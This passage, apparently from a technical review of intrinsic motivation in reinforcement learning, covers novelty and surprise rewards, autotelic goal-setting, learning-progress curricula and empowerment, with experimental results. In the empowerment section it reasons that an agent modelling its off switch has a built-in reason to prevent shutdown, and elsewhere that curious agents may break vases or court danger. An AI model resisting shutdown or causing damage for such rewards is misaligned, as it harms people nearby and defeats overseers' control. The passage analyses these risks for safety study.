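Inverse-model features filter out leaves in a breeze because the agent's actions don't affect them, but they don't filter out a television if the agent has the remote control. A change of channel reveals which button the agent pressed, so training encourages the encoder to keep the picture. Burda and colleagues' maze exploited this weakness. The features can also leave out something important because the agent can't immediately influence it.

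RND's prediction target is deterministic, but its input images can still be random, and each new frame of static may be unlike the frames in the training data. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a maze test in which the agent carried a television it could watch at any time. RND gave the highest rewards for watching the television. Adding a memory of past surprises reduced the distraction but did not remove it.

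*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a test in a four-room maze where one room had an extra coordinate that changed at random at every step. An RND agent spent roughly two to four times as much time in that room as an agent trained to reach a goal without a novelty bonus. Its success rate fell modestly, by about 11%, against 8% for the other agent. The RND agent covered 91% of the possible states, against 36%, but this overstated how well it explored because each random value in the noisy room counted as a new state.

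Another approach estimates how much of the error is noise and subtracts it from the reward. For the coin-flip screen, this would leave a reward of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a television that agents could switch on barely affected those with this reward, while those rewarded for the full error explored far fewer states. But the estimate can be wrong early in training, when a difficult pattern and pure noise can produce the same errors. If the model labels the pattern as noise, the agent loses the reward for studying it.

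Rewarding learning progress is in principle the best solution to the noisy TV problem, but progress is hard to measure. Suppose the robot's estimate for the coin-flip screen is slightly off, at p = 0.6 for heads. Its error is 0.16 when heads comes up and 0.36 when tails does. When heads follows tails, the error drops by 0.20, which looks like more progress than the robot ever gets from pushing the door. Averaging over many looks removes most of this false progress, but it also delays the signal.

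Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, identified another source of false progress. Say a robot's error is 0.4 when it tries to grip a ball and 0.1 when it follows a moving light. If it switches from the ball to the light, its error falls by 0.3, although it has learned nothing. A robot with this reward would keep switching between activities. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, avoids this by sorting situations into regions and measuring progress separately within each region, so that it compares gripping only with earlier gripping. (The same idea works for an agent's success at goals it sets itself.)

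The algorithm was tested on a physical robot on a baby's play mat. As the theory predicts, the robot began with what was easy to learn, moved on to harder things, and avoided situations where it could learn nothing. However, a play mat has far fewer distractions than a house.

Learning progress has been difficult to measure at scale. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it, and Burda and colleagues considered such methods hard to scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) offers a new method for monitoring learning progress but still describes robust exploration in the presence of noisy televisions as an open problem.

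### Montezuma's Revenge

For years the standard test of these rewards was the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Burda and colleagues report in the RND paper that an agent acting at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

Bellemare and colleagues added a pseudo-count bonus to an agent that learned from the game's images. Most published agents at the time scored close to zero. Their agent was regularly visiting 15 rooms within 50 million frames of play, and in one run it consistently scored 6,600 points.

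Two years later, Burda and colleagues trained agents for 1.97 billion frames, using 128 copies of the game at once. Their RND agent averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753. An otherwise similar agent without a bonus scored 2,497, and one rewarded for surprise, measured as error in predicting the next image's features, scored 400.

This happened because the researchers had accidentally created a noisy TV. They had made the game repeat the previous action at random to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent at the boundary between two rooms therefore couldn't predict which room it would be in next, so the surprise-seeking agent ended up moving back and forth across the boundary.

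The RND agent had a different limitation. Burda and colleagues concluded that it could handle the consequences of short-term decisions but not plans that stretch over a whole level. The first level contains four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors for immediate points. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent only rarely stumbled on the solution.

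### Detachment

Another failure occurs when the agent loses track of interesting areas to explore from because the bonus has worn off. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls this *detachment*.

For example, a robot that receives the count bonus might start between two long corridors. It walks halfway down the left corridor a hundred times, so each spot along the way now earns only 0.1. Then it happens to turn right, where every spot still earns 1, and it spends the next week there. Once it has used up the bonus in the right corridor, nothing draws it back to the unexplored half of the left one. The way there leads through spots that earn almost nothing, and the robot has never received a reward from beyond them. After a week of training on the right corridor, its policy may no longer even get it to the halfway point of the left one.

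An agent can also fail while trying to return, which the same paper calls *derailment*. Suppose the way back takes 100 exact steps and the agent explores by acting at random 5% of the time. It then has less than a 1% chance of making the trip without a random action.

*Go-Explore* (2019) addresses both problems with an archive. The algorithm stores every interestingly different state it has reached, along with a way to get there, so the agent can return to a promising corridor however long it has been elsewhere. It picks a stored state, goes back to it without exploring on the way, and only then starts to explore.

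### What exploration methods achieve in 2026

The highest scores now come from methods that search the game in a similar way. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduces one called GowU. It runs many copies of the game and plays a short burst of mostly random moves in each. When a copy loses a life, GowU replaces it with a duplicate of the surviving copy that has the most points, breaking ties by the highest RND error. A second phase then trains a policy on the best routes, starting near the end of each route and working backwards.

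Mhammedi and Cohan compare average scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, taking the figures for other methods from the original papers:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 |
| MEME, an intrinsic-reward agent | 9,429 |
| BYOL-Hindsight, an intrinsic-reward agent designed to handle randomness | about 14,500 |
| Go-Explore, without game-specific knowledge | 43,791 |
| GowU, best routes found during exploration | 98,249 |
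| GowU, trained policy | 196,312 |

On *Pitfall!*, where RND scored −3, GowU's trained policy averages 101,972. These comparisons aren't quite like for like, because GowU must save and restore the game at will, which an ordinary player can't do, and Go-Explore explored a version of the game without randomness. Exploration in GowU took up to 400 million frames per run on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but training the final policy took far more.

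GowU still depends on novelty. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the uncertainty measure, exploration failed. But no policy learns to maximise that measure, and the second phase trains only on the game's own score. This is interesting for safety because it shows that a designer can use curiosity to collect experience without training the final agent to be curious.

Agents that can't restore a saved game have also improved. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns from a single continuous stream of play. It looks for features of the game that change slowly, such as which part of a level the agent is in, and trains skills that push each feature up or down. Lintunen and Machado report that Wayfarer achieved the best results of any single-stream agent on ten hard Atari games, with some of the largest gains on *Montezuma's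 Revenge*.

A skill could earn Wayfarer's reward while doing nothing, because a countdown timer also changes slowly and the skill would get credit for "changing" it. To prevent this, Wayfarer uses a version of Pathak and colleagues' inverse model to restrict the features to what the agent controls.

Some recent work still relies on hints from the designer. In *TopoExplore* (2026), the archive methods read the level, room, keys and position in *Montezuma's Revenge* from the game's memory. A robot in a kitchen has no such memory, and nobody can restore the kitchen to an earlier state.

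### A new room and a broken vase

These rewards don't depend on what signals stand for, so none of them includes a penalty for damage. Suppose a robot has seen a vase 400 times, so that looking at it again earns 1/√400 = 0.05. If the robot knocks the vase over, the pieces on the floor are a new state and earn 1. Walking into a new room also earns 1, so the formula gives the robot no reason to prefer entering the room to breaking the vase.

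Rewards for surprise have the same problem. Each vase breaks slightly differently, so a robot rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by breaking vases, just as it can by watching static. A robot rewarded for learning progress should stop once its predictions of what happens to a falling vase no longer improve, but it may break several before then.

Rewarding novelty may even draw an agent towards danger. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and slipped between laser gates. They suggest this happens because dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Oudeyer and colleagues describe how a robot that seeks unpredictability might keep running into a wall at speed because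 it can't predict how it will bounce.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that death was "to be avoided only if it is boring". Their agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well. A robot that falls down the stairs isn't sent back to a familiar place and may well land somewhere it has never been, so a reward for novelty might not teach it to avoid falling.

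## How do competence motives lead an agent to set its own goals?

A competence motive rewards an agent for reaching goals, or for getting better at reaching them, so the agent needs goals. By contrast, it can earn rewards for novelty or surprise without pursuing any goal. If people don't supply goals, an agent with a competence motive has to come up with its own. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end".

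### The autotelic loop

In their framework, a goal consists of a compact description, z, and an achievement function, R, that measures how well the agent has done. For a robot learning to open a drawer, z might be 20, for an opening of 20 centimetres. R might return 1 if the drawer ends up within a centimetre of that, and 0 otherwise.

An autotelic agent repeats five steps:

1. It represents the goals it could pursue, such as every distance from 0 to 40 centimetres.
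2. It observes its situation and chooses one goal, say 20.
3. It attempts the goal using a *goal-conditioned policy*, which picks actions based on the goal as well as the state.
4. It scores the attempt with R.
5. It updates the policy to make success more likely, and may also revise how it represents, scores and chooses goals.

An agent can learn even from a failed attempt. If the drawer sticks at 8 centimetres, the robot can relabel the attempt as a successful attempt to open it 8 centimetres. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, greatly reduces the practice an agent needs.

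Agents differ in how much of the goal-setting process they control. In the simplest designs, engineers fix how goals are described, which goals are possible and how they are scored, and the agent only chooses among them. Whether an agent counts as "autotelic" can also depend on where one draws its boundary. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, picks a weighting between intrinsic and extrinsic reward before each episode. Its designers didn't call this weighting a goal, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 is autotelic if one counts the mechanism that picks the weighting as part of the agent.

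So saying that an agent "sets its own goals" may mean only that it chooses them from a predefined set. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes the related point that curiosity-driven and autotelic agents can behave in diverse ways without a fixed task, but that an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress.

Most agents can choose only goals that resemble what they have already encountered. A system called IMAGINE forms new goals by describing goals in sentences and recombining them, so an agent that has practised "grasp the red cup" and "push the blue box" could set itself the goal "push the red cup".

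### Choosing goals by learning progress

An agent that chooses goals at random wastes time on those it has mastered and those it can't reach. A common remedy is to choose goals by learning progress, here the change in the agent's success rate rather than in its prediction error. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, describe the rule in CURIOUS, a system that learns to move cubes with a simulated robot arm. It sorts goals into N groups and chooses group i with probability

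p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LPᵢ| / Σ|LPⱼ|

where LPᵢ is the recent change in the success rate for group i. The parameter ε, between 0 and 1, reserves some practice for every group, in case a hopeless goal has become learnable. Here is the result for three goals, treating each as its own group and setting ε to 0.2:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
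| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 7% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 87% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

The agent mostly practises B. It has nothing left to gain from A, and C is either impossible or still too hard.

Because the agent uses the absolute value of LP, a fall in success counts as much as a rise. If its success at A later drops from 0.95 to 0.85 while B rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the agent practises both goals equally and can relearn what it is forgetting. Another version multiplies progress by the failure rate. It would score A at 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 and B at 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040, so the agent would still favour B.

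A simpler rule is to practise goals of intermediate difficulty, but this fails when success depends on luck. Suppose goal D is to make a coin land heads. The agent succeeds half the time however long it practises, so D always looks moderately difficult, even though learning progress on it is in principle zero. This is the noisy-TV problem with an unlearnable goal in place of an unpredictable picture.

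In practice, random variation can look like progress here, as it can with prediction error. If the agent compares two batches of ten coin tosses, the proportion of heads will differ by about 0.18 on average, almost as much as the real progress on B. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a language-model system, where a learning-progress signal did worse than plain prediction error because of estimation problems.

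### Learning skills without named goals

An agent can also develop skills without any description of what they should achieve. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method known as DIAYN that asks only that the skills differ from one another. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill number z at random and follows the corresponding policy. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at the states the agent visits and guesses the number. The agent earns more reward when the guess is better:

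r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, the reward is 2 bits if q(z|s) is 1, 1.85 bits if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 0.25, the level of chance.

This reward comes from a mutual-information objective. DIAYN maximises

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

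where S is the state, A the action and Z the skill. On the right-hand side, H(Z) is as large as possible because the agent draws all skills equally often. H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the skill once one has seen the state, and making it small means making skills recognisable. H(A|S,Z) rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. Without this last term, two skills could differ by a hair's breadth and still be easy to tell apart. A skill that acts fairly randomly has to stay well away from the others to remain recognisable. Eysenbach and colleagues note that one can interpret the method as maximising empowerment.

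"Diversity Is All You Need" tested its method, DIAYN, on simulated bodies. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. On some standard benchmarks, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task reward. But the agent gets as much reward for falling over as for running if the discriminator recognises both equally easily. The reward for a skill also never fades, because the skill remains recognisable.

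The term log p(z) is the same for every skill, but including it in the formula determines whether the agent benefits from continuing to run. Without it, the reward is log q(z|s), which is never above zero, so the agent would do best to end each episode as soon as possible. Subtracting log p(z) makes the reward at least zero whenever the discriminator does no worse than chance, which gives the agent an incentive to stay alive.

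### Competence means several things

Deci and Ryan's theory of human motivation treats competence as a single need. Lintunen and colleagues start from four meanings of competence in the theory's texts and match each to formulas from reinforcement learning. Agents built on different formulas would behave quite differently.

*Effectance* is the experience of causing something to happen, whether or not one intended it. A system called RIDE offers a reward of this kind:

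r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

The numerator measures how much the agent's features of the scene changed in one step, and N(s′) counts visits to the resulting state. If opening a drawer changes the features by 2 and the robot has seen the open drawer 100 times, it earns 0.2. It earns 6 for pulling down a shelf of dishes if that changes the features by 6 and it has never seen the result before.

*Skill use* is the experience of exercising an ability. DIAYN fits this definition. A robot built on it would keep opening drawers, spinning on the spot or lying on the floor, as long as each activity could be told apart from the others.

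*Task performance* means doing well at something one set out to do. In a system called RIG, the agent generates a goal from what it has previously seen and earns more the closer it gets:

r = −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖

The full formula can also weight some features more than others. RIG samples its goals, so the agent can't pick the easiest. If the agent chose goals to maximise this reward, it could choose to leave the drawer where it is.

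*Capacity growth* is an increase in the strength or range of an agent's skills. A robot rewarded for learning progress would practice with a drawer until it stopped improving, then move on to something else.

Lintunen and colleagues find that learning progress can formalise parts of three of these meanings: skill use, task performance and capacity growth. They don't claim to have shown which formula best describes people, and they call for experiments to find out. Their analysis is already useful for artificial agents, because "motivated by competence" could describe both the robot that leaves the drawer alone and the one that pulls down the shelf.

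### Predicting progress over thousands of goals

Learning progress is easy to track for three goals but not for the huge number that can be expressed in language. Testing 25,000 goals ten times each would take 250,000 attempts, and the agent would have to repeat the tests as it learned. Engineers can group similar goals and measure progress for each group, but they have to know in advance which goals belong together.

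Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, train a language model to predict an agent's success instead. The model reads a goal and estimates the probability that the agent will achieve it, and training adjusts the estimate to match recent outcomes. MAGELLAN also keeps older copies of the predictor, so it can calculate progress as

|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C is the estimated probability of success at goal g. The model represents related goals in similar ways, so practising one goal also updates the estimates for its neighbours.

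Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text world where an agent grasps objects and grows plants and animals. To grow a lion, for example, the agent needs water in the scene, because it can't obtain plants without it. They gave the agent 25,000 goals. About 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping something, and only 0.1%, about 25, involved growing a carnivore. After 500,000 episodes, the agent using MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goals. No other method did this without goal groups defined by an expert.

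The agent learned even faster with expert groups, because the expert had put all the impossible goals together, which made them easy to avoid. MAGELLAN's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't need an expert. On new goals, its predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for expert groups and 0.53 for a method that tracks each goal separately and so assumes the agent will fail at anything new. MAGELLAN's average error for carnivores was 0.30. The agent was a small language model in a tightly controlled world, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to real-world settings.

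### Asking a language model what is interesting

Rewarding learning progress can also lead an agent to keep practising variations of the same thing. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. The agent can learn each configuration, so each one provides some progress.

OMNI uses a language model to filter the goals. The model receives a description of the environment and a list of tasks the agent already does well, then predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of every "boring" task by 0.001, so the agent almost never practises it.

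The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time:

| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned, out of 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
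|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 0.52 |
| Learning progress with OMNI's filter | 82 | 14 | 0.78 |

In a second environment with 1,364 tasks, the agent learned eight with the filter and four without it.

These results show that the filter helps, but not that it captures what people find interesting. Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were interesting, and the boring tasks were mostly repetitions of those. The filter also worked when the boring tasks were combinations or synonyms of interesting ones, but these are also fairly obvious kinds of redundancy.

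Zhang and colleagues went further by having GPT-4 invent tasks in a simulated kitchen and write code to check whether the agent had completed them. One task it suggested was to slice a potato with a knife. The code checks that the potato is visible, then that the knife is visible, then that the potato is sliced. It doesn't check whether the agent used the knife or left the rest of the kitchen intact.

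Later systems have given language models more of this work. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) generates the code for whole environments, then judges whether each new task is interesting by comparing it with similar ones in an archive. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has a model write tasks as programs that build a game world, set rules such as how often monsters appear, and report whether the agent succeeded. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of training tasks as a decision problem aimed at maximising the learner's later performance.

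Some recent work relies on neither language models nor learning progress. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) selects self-imposed goals by how difficult they remain after the agent has had a chance to adapt, and leaves a learning-progress version to future work. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* concedes that several language-model systems for scientific discovery can set themselves subgoals within a task, but argues that they don't yet formulate the problems they work on.

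### Do language models choose goals as people do?

OMNI depends on the assumption that language models have learned what people find interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of five models with those of 175 people. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, and learning a simple recipe could help with a harder one. Players received no extra reward for learning recipes, and nobody told them there would be a test at the end.

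People gradually explored and learned to make different potions, and their approaches varied a good deal. Most of the models either kept making one potion they had already worked out or performed surprisingly badly. Repeated runs of the same model were much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as the human participants would, helped only a little.

Choosing a solved potion over and over is the opposite of pursuing learning progress. However, the experiment doesn't test OMNI directly. Its models chose goals for themselves, while OMNI asks a model to select goals for another agent and combines the model's answers with measured progress. OMNI would sharply reduce practice on a potion once the agent had mastered it. For such systems, the study mainly shows that a model's choice of goals can't be taken as a stand-in for human judgement without checking. Molinaro and colleagues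 note that their findings still need confirmation in applied settings.

### The content of the goals

A competence motive rewards mastery of a goal regardless of what the goal is. In the example with three goals, the agent spends 87% of its practice on B whether B is folding towels or unlocking the medicine cabinet, provided the success rates are the same. What it practises depends on which goals it can represent and on the rule that selects among them, so a designer can intervene at those two points.

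Such interventions can be simple. Eysenbach and colleagues showed the discriminator only the position of the ant's centre of mass, which steered DIAYN towards skills that move the body around. In an early system by Barto, Singh and Chentanez, the agent learned skills only for events the designers had marked as important, such as turning on a light or ringing a bell. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, call the representation of goals "of paramount importance" because it shapes the order in which an agent learns its skills. The representation also matters for safety, since an agent doesn't deliberately practise a goal it can't represent.

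But restricting the list of goals doesn't restrict how the agent reaches them. The achievement function for "the cup is on the table" may return 1 even if the robot knocked over a vase on the way. An agent guided by learning progress also favours goals at which it still often fails, such as one with a success rate of 0.30. Those failures are harmless if the goal is to stack foam blocks, but they can cause harm if it is to carry a full glass or pour boiling water.

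Language makes the list of possible goals itself hard to control. Little-Zoo has about 20 million possible goals, and a person who checked one per minute without a break would need 38 years. OMNI does filter goals by their content, but it filters for interest, and many harmful things are interesting. A designer could also use a model to screen goals for harm, but its answers would need the same kind of checking as its judgements of interest. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that an autotelic agent's range of behaviours may quickly become intractable for the experimenter, and suggest that this is perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents.

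## What does a built-in drive for power do?

A drive for power rewards an agent for being able to bring about many different outcomes, whether or not it does so, while a competence motive rewards it for reaching goals. The main version in artificial agents is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it gives them an extra option.

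### Counting reachable outcomes

Empowerment treats the agent's actions as messages and its later sensor readings as what arrives at the other end of a communication channel. The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can carry per use. For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead, empowerment is

𝔈ₙ(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(a₁…aₙ ; s′ | s)

where a₁…aₙ is a sequence of actions, s′ is what the agent observes after the last one, and I is mutual information. The maximum runs over every possible way of choosing among the sequences. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do, whatever it actually does. A robot that never touches the key beside a locked door still gets credit for being able to use it.

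If the result of every action is certain, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Suppose an agent on a large grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and observes only its own position. A move into a wall leaves it in place.

| Steps ahead | Action sequences | Cells reachable from the open | Empowerment in the open | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment in a corner |
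|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 10 | 3.32 bits |

The number of cells grows more slowly than the number of sequences because many sequences end in the same place. Going left and then right, for example, has the same result as staying put twice.

In the simplest, greedy way of acting on empowerment, the agent predicts the state each action would lead to, calculates that state's empowerment, and takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment. On this grid, it would move out of the corner into the open.

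Klyubin and colleagues first tested empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to about 46 reachable cells. Cells with higher empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. The agent could therefore find central places by looking only five steps ahead, although Salge and colleagues warn that this fails if something important lies just beyond that range.

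### Noise, sensors and the horizon

Randomness lowers empowerment, just as the friend's mistakes made her calls about the coin less informative. If an agent can go left or right but each action has the opposite effect one time in ten, it has 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of one. Static on a screen adds no empowerment because the agent can't control it, but a television with a good remote control does. If eight buttons reliably bring up eight channels that the agent can tell apart, they give it three bits for as long as the television works.

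Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. In another early experiment, the grid had a box in the middle. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment was highest near the box, because the agent could change both its own position and the box's. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. A fixed box lowered the empowerment of nearby cells by blocking the agent's path, whether or not the agent could see it.

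The horizon n matters just as much. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a three-by-three room has the same empowerment as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the ten-by-ten maze can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and it has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

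### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

For a small world with noise, programmers can use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It first gives every action sequence the same probability, then repeatedly raises the probability of those whose results stand out from the average result. The probabilities converge on the distribution that transmits the most information.

The number of sequences soon makes this impractical. An agent with 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps has about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), the agent instead simulates 1,000 random sequences, counts the different places they lead to, and takes the logarithm. This works only where the result of each action is certain.

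Sampling misses some outcomes. If a fraction p of all sequences leads to an outcome, the chance that m samples include it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With 1,000 samples, the agent is almost certain to find an outcome that one sequence in 100 leads to, but it has only about a 10% chance of finding one that one sequence in 10,000 leads to. The estimate therefore favours outcomes that the agent can reach in many ways. Salge and colleagues consider this useful because the agent is less likely to lose such options.

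Continuous movements cause a different problem, because an agent that could set a motor to any real number and read the result back perfectly could transmit unlimited information with a single action. Engineers therefore have to assume some noise and a limit on the strength of the actions, and these assumptions can change what the agent does. For example, an empowerment-seeking controller with a weak motor swings a pendulum up and balances it upright, but with a strong motor it may leave the pendulum hanging, since it can reach every useful position from there.

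Agents that learn from experience can train a network to approximate the quantity. DIAYN's discriminator does roughly this by predicting which skill the agent is using from the state it is in.

### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

Salge and colleagues tested their sampling method in a block world modelled on *Minecraft*. On each turn, an agent could move in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of six neighbouring positions, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It had a perfect model of the world and always took the action that led to the highest estimated 15-step empowerment. The estimate counted only the places where the agent itself could end up.

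The first experiment placed agents with three kinds of body in identical worlds, three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five layers. After 1,000 turns the worlds looked quite different:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and built staircases from the earth, which gave it access to the upper levels.
- An agent that could fly removed the earth from the middle of the world, because blocks were only obstacles to it.
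- An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, since any hole it dug would have trapped it.

The empowerment estimate for the agent that couldn't climb included the places at the bottom of holes it could dig, even though it could never have got out. This matters for safety because empowerment counts irreversible options as much as reversible ones. A variant called *sustainable empowerment* counts only states from which the agent could return.

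In the second experiment, a stream of lava cut the agent off from the larger part of its world. Touching the lava or standing next to it was fatal. The agent usually picked up a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and walked across. Nobody had given it the goal of crossing, but each step increased the number of places it could reach.

In the third, lava spread across the surface every five turns. Most agents built a small island and stood on it. Others dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

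The agents avoided death without any penalty for dying. A dead agent's actions change nothing, so its empowerment is zero, and actions that lead there come last. The same arithmetic applies to an off switch. If a robot's model includes the switch, the states in which someone has pressed it also score zero, and the robot has a built-in reason to prevent them. (Whether agents without such a drive would resist too is a separate question.)

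These agents had a perfect model of a world without randomness, so their survival record is weak evidence of how robots would fare in real buildings. But the experiments show that an agent with no task may still change its surroundings a lot. The climbing agent, for example, took apart the ground it stood on.

### Empowerment and curiosity in the same world

Agents rarely have a perfect model of their world. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared empowerment with novelty and information gain in agents that had to learn how their world worked. The world was a grid with walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice on which the agent slipped in random directions. The agent started in a corner room and had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid.

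The first set of agents kept a table of what each action had done in each position. Mantiuk and colleagues repeated each agent's 10,000-step run five times. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it often died because it kept trying to learn how the unpredictable ice behaved and slid into lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died, because it never left its starting position.

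The experiment's setup helps explain this result. The agents could step forward, turn left or turn right, and Mantiuk and colleagues used a horizon of one step, so empowerment could not exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent reaches that maximum as soon as it knows what its three actions do where it stands, since even walking into a wall has a different result from turning. The agent also underestimated the empowerment available in places it hadn't visited, because it initially assumed that actions there had random results. A longer horizon might have given it a reason to leave.

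An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment did better. It explored most of the world, avoided the ice once it had learned that the ice was uncontrollable, and discovered more states per death.

The second set used Dreamer, an agent that learns its own compressed model of the world from images, and ran for a million steps. The empowerment-seeker now explored the whole starting room but still didn't get through the gap. Mantiuk and colleagues then trained agents in four simpler kinds of world and tested them on tasks in new worlds. Novelty and information gain led to better results when the effects of actions were certain, while empowerment worked better when they were uncertain. In predictable worlds, the empowerment-seeker settled in a "comfort zone" away from obstacles. When walls or balls moved at random, it roamed to stay in control. Agents that combined empowerment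 with information gain generally did at least as well as agents with either motive alone.

Empowerment was therefore a poor motive for exploring. Salge and colleagues instead describe it as a complement to curiosity, meant for choosing good states once the agent knows how its surroundings work, and the grid-world results fit this. The results also suggest that an empowerment-seeker's caution comes partly from ignorance, so it may not last as the agent learns.

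### Do people explore by gaining control?

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) asked whether people explore as if driven by any of these motives. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older play Crafter for up to 20 minutes, without telling them the aim of the game or showing a score. They also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each. One had a reward for visiting varied states, another a novelty-based reward meant to encourage information gain, and the third an extrinsic reward for game achievements such as making a pickaxe.

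Adults outperformed both intrinsically motivated agents on all five measures of exploration. The agents needed more than 100 times as much play to reach a similar level.

The researchers then measured three quantities in each player's record: the variety of states visited (entropy), information gain per step, and empowerment. People who unlocked more achievements had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be a better guide early in exploration, and empowerment may be a better guide later.

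An earlier workshop version of the study, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (Du, Kosoy and colleagues), also reported a correlation with information gain. The 2025 version does not, which is a reason to treat the remaining correlations with some caution.

Part of the link between achievements and empowerment also probably comes from how the empowerment score is calculated. Lidayan and colleagues calculated one-step empowerment for each state from the player's own experience and added up the results, so unexplored states count for little. Because the definition of a state includes the inventory, a player who makes more tools gets into more states, and each new state can add to the total.

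The study is better evidence that good explorers gain control than that they explore *in order to* gain it. It also doesn't show how well an empowerment reward would work in Crafter, since none of the agents had one.

### Keeping options open or using them

An empowered agent may never use its options. The *maximum occupancy principle*, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, rewards an agent for using them. The agent maximises the expected value of

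Σ γᵗ [α·H(A|sₜ) + β·H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

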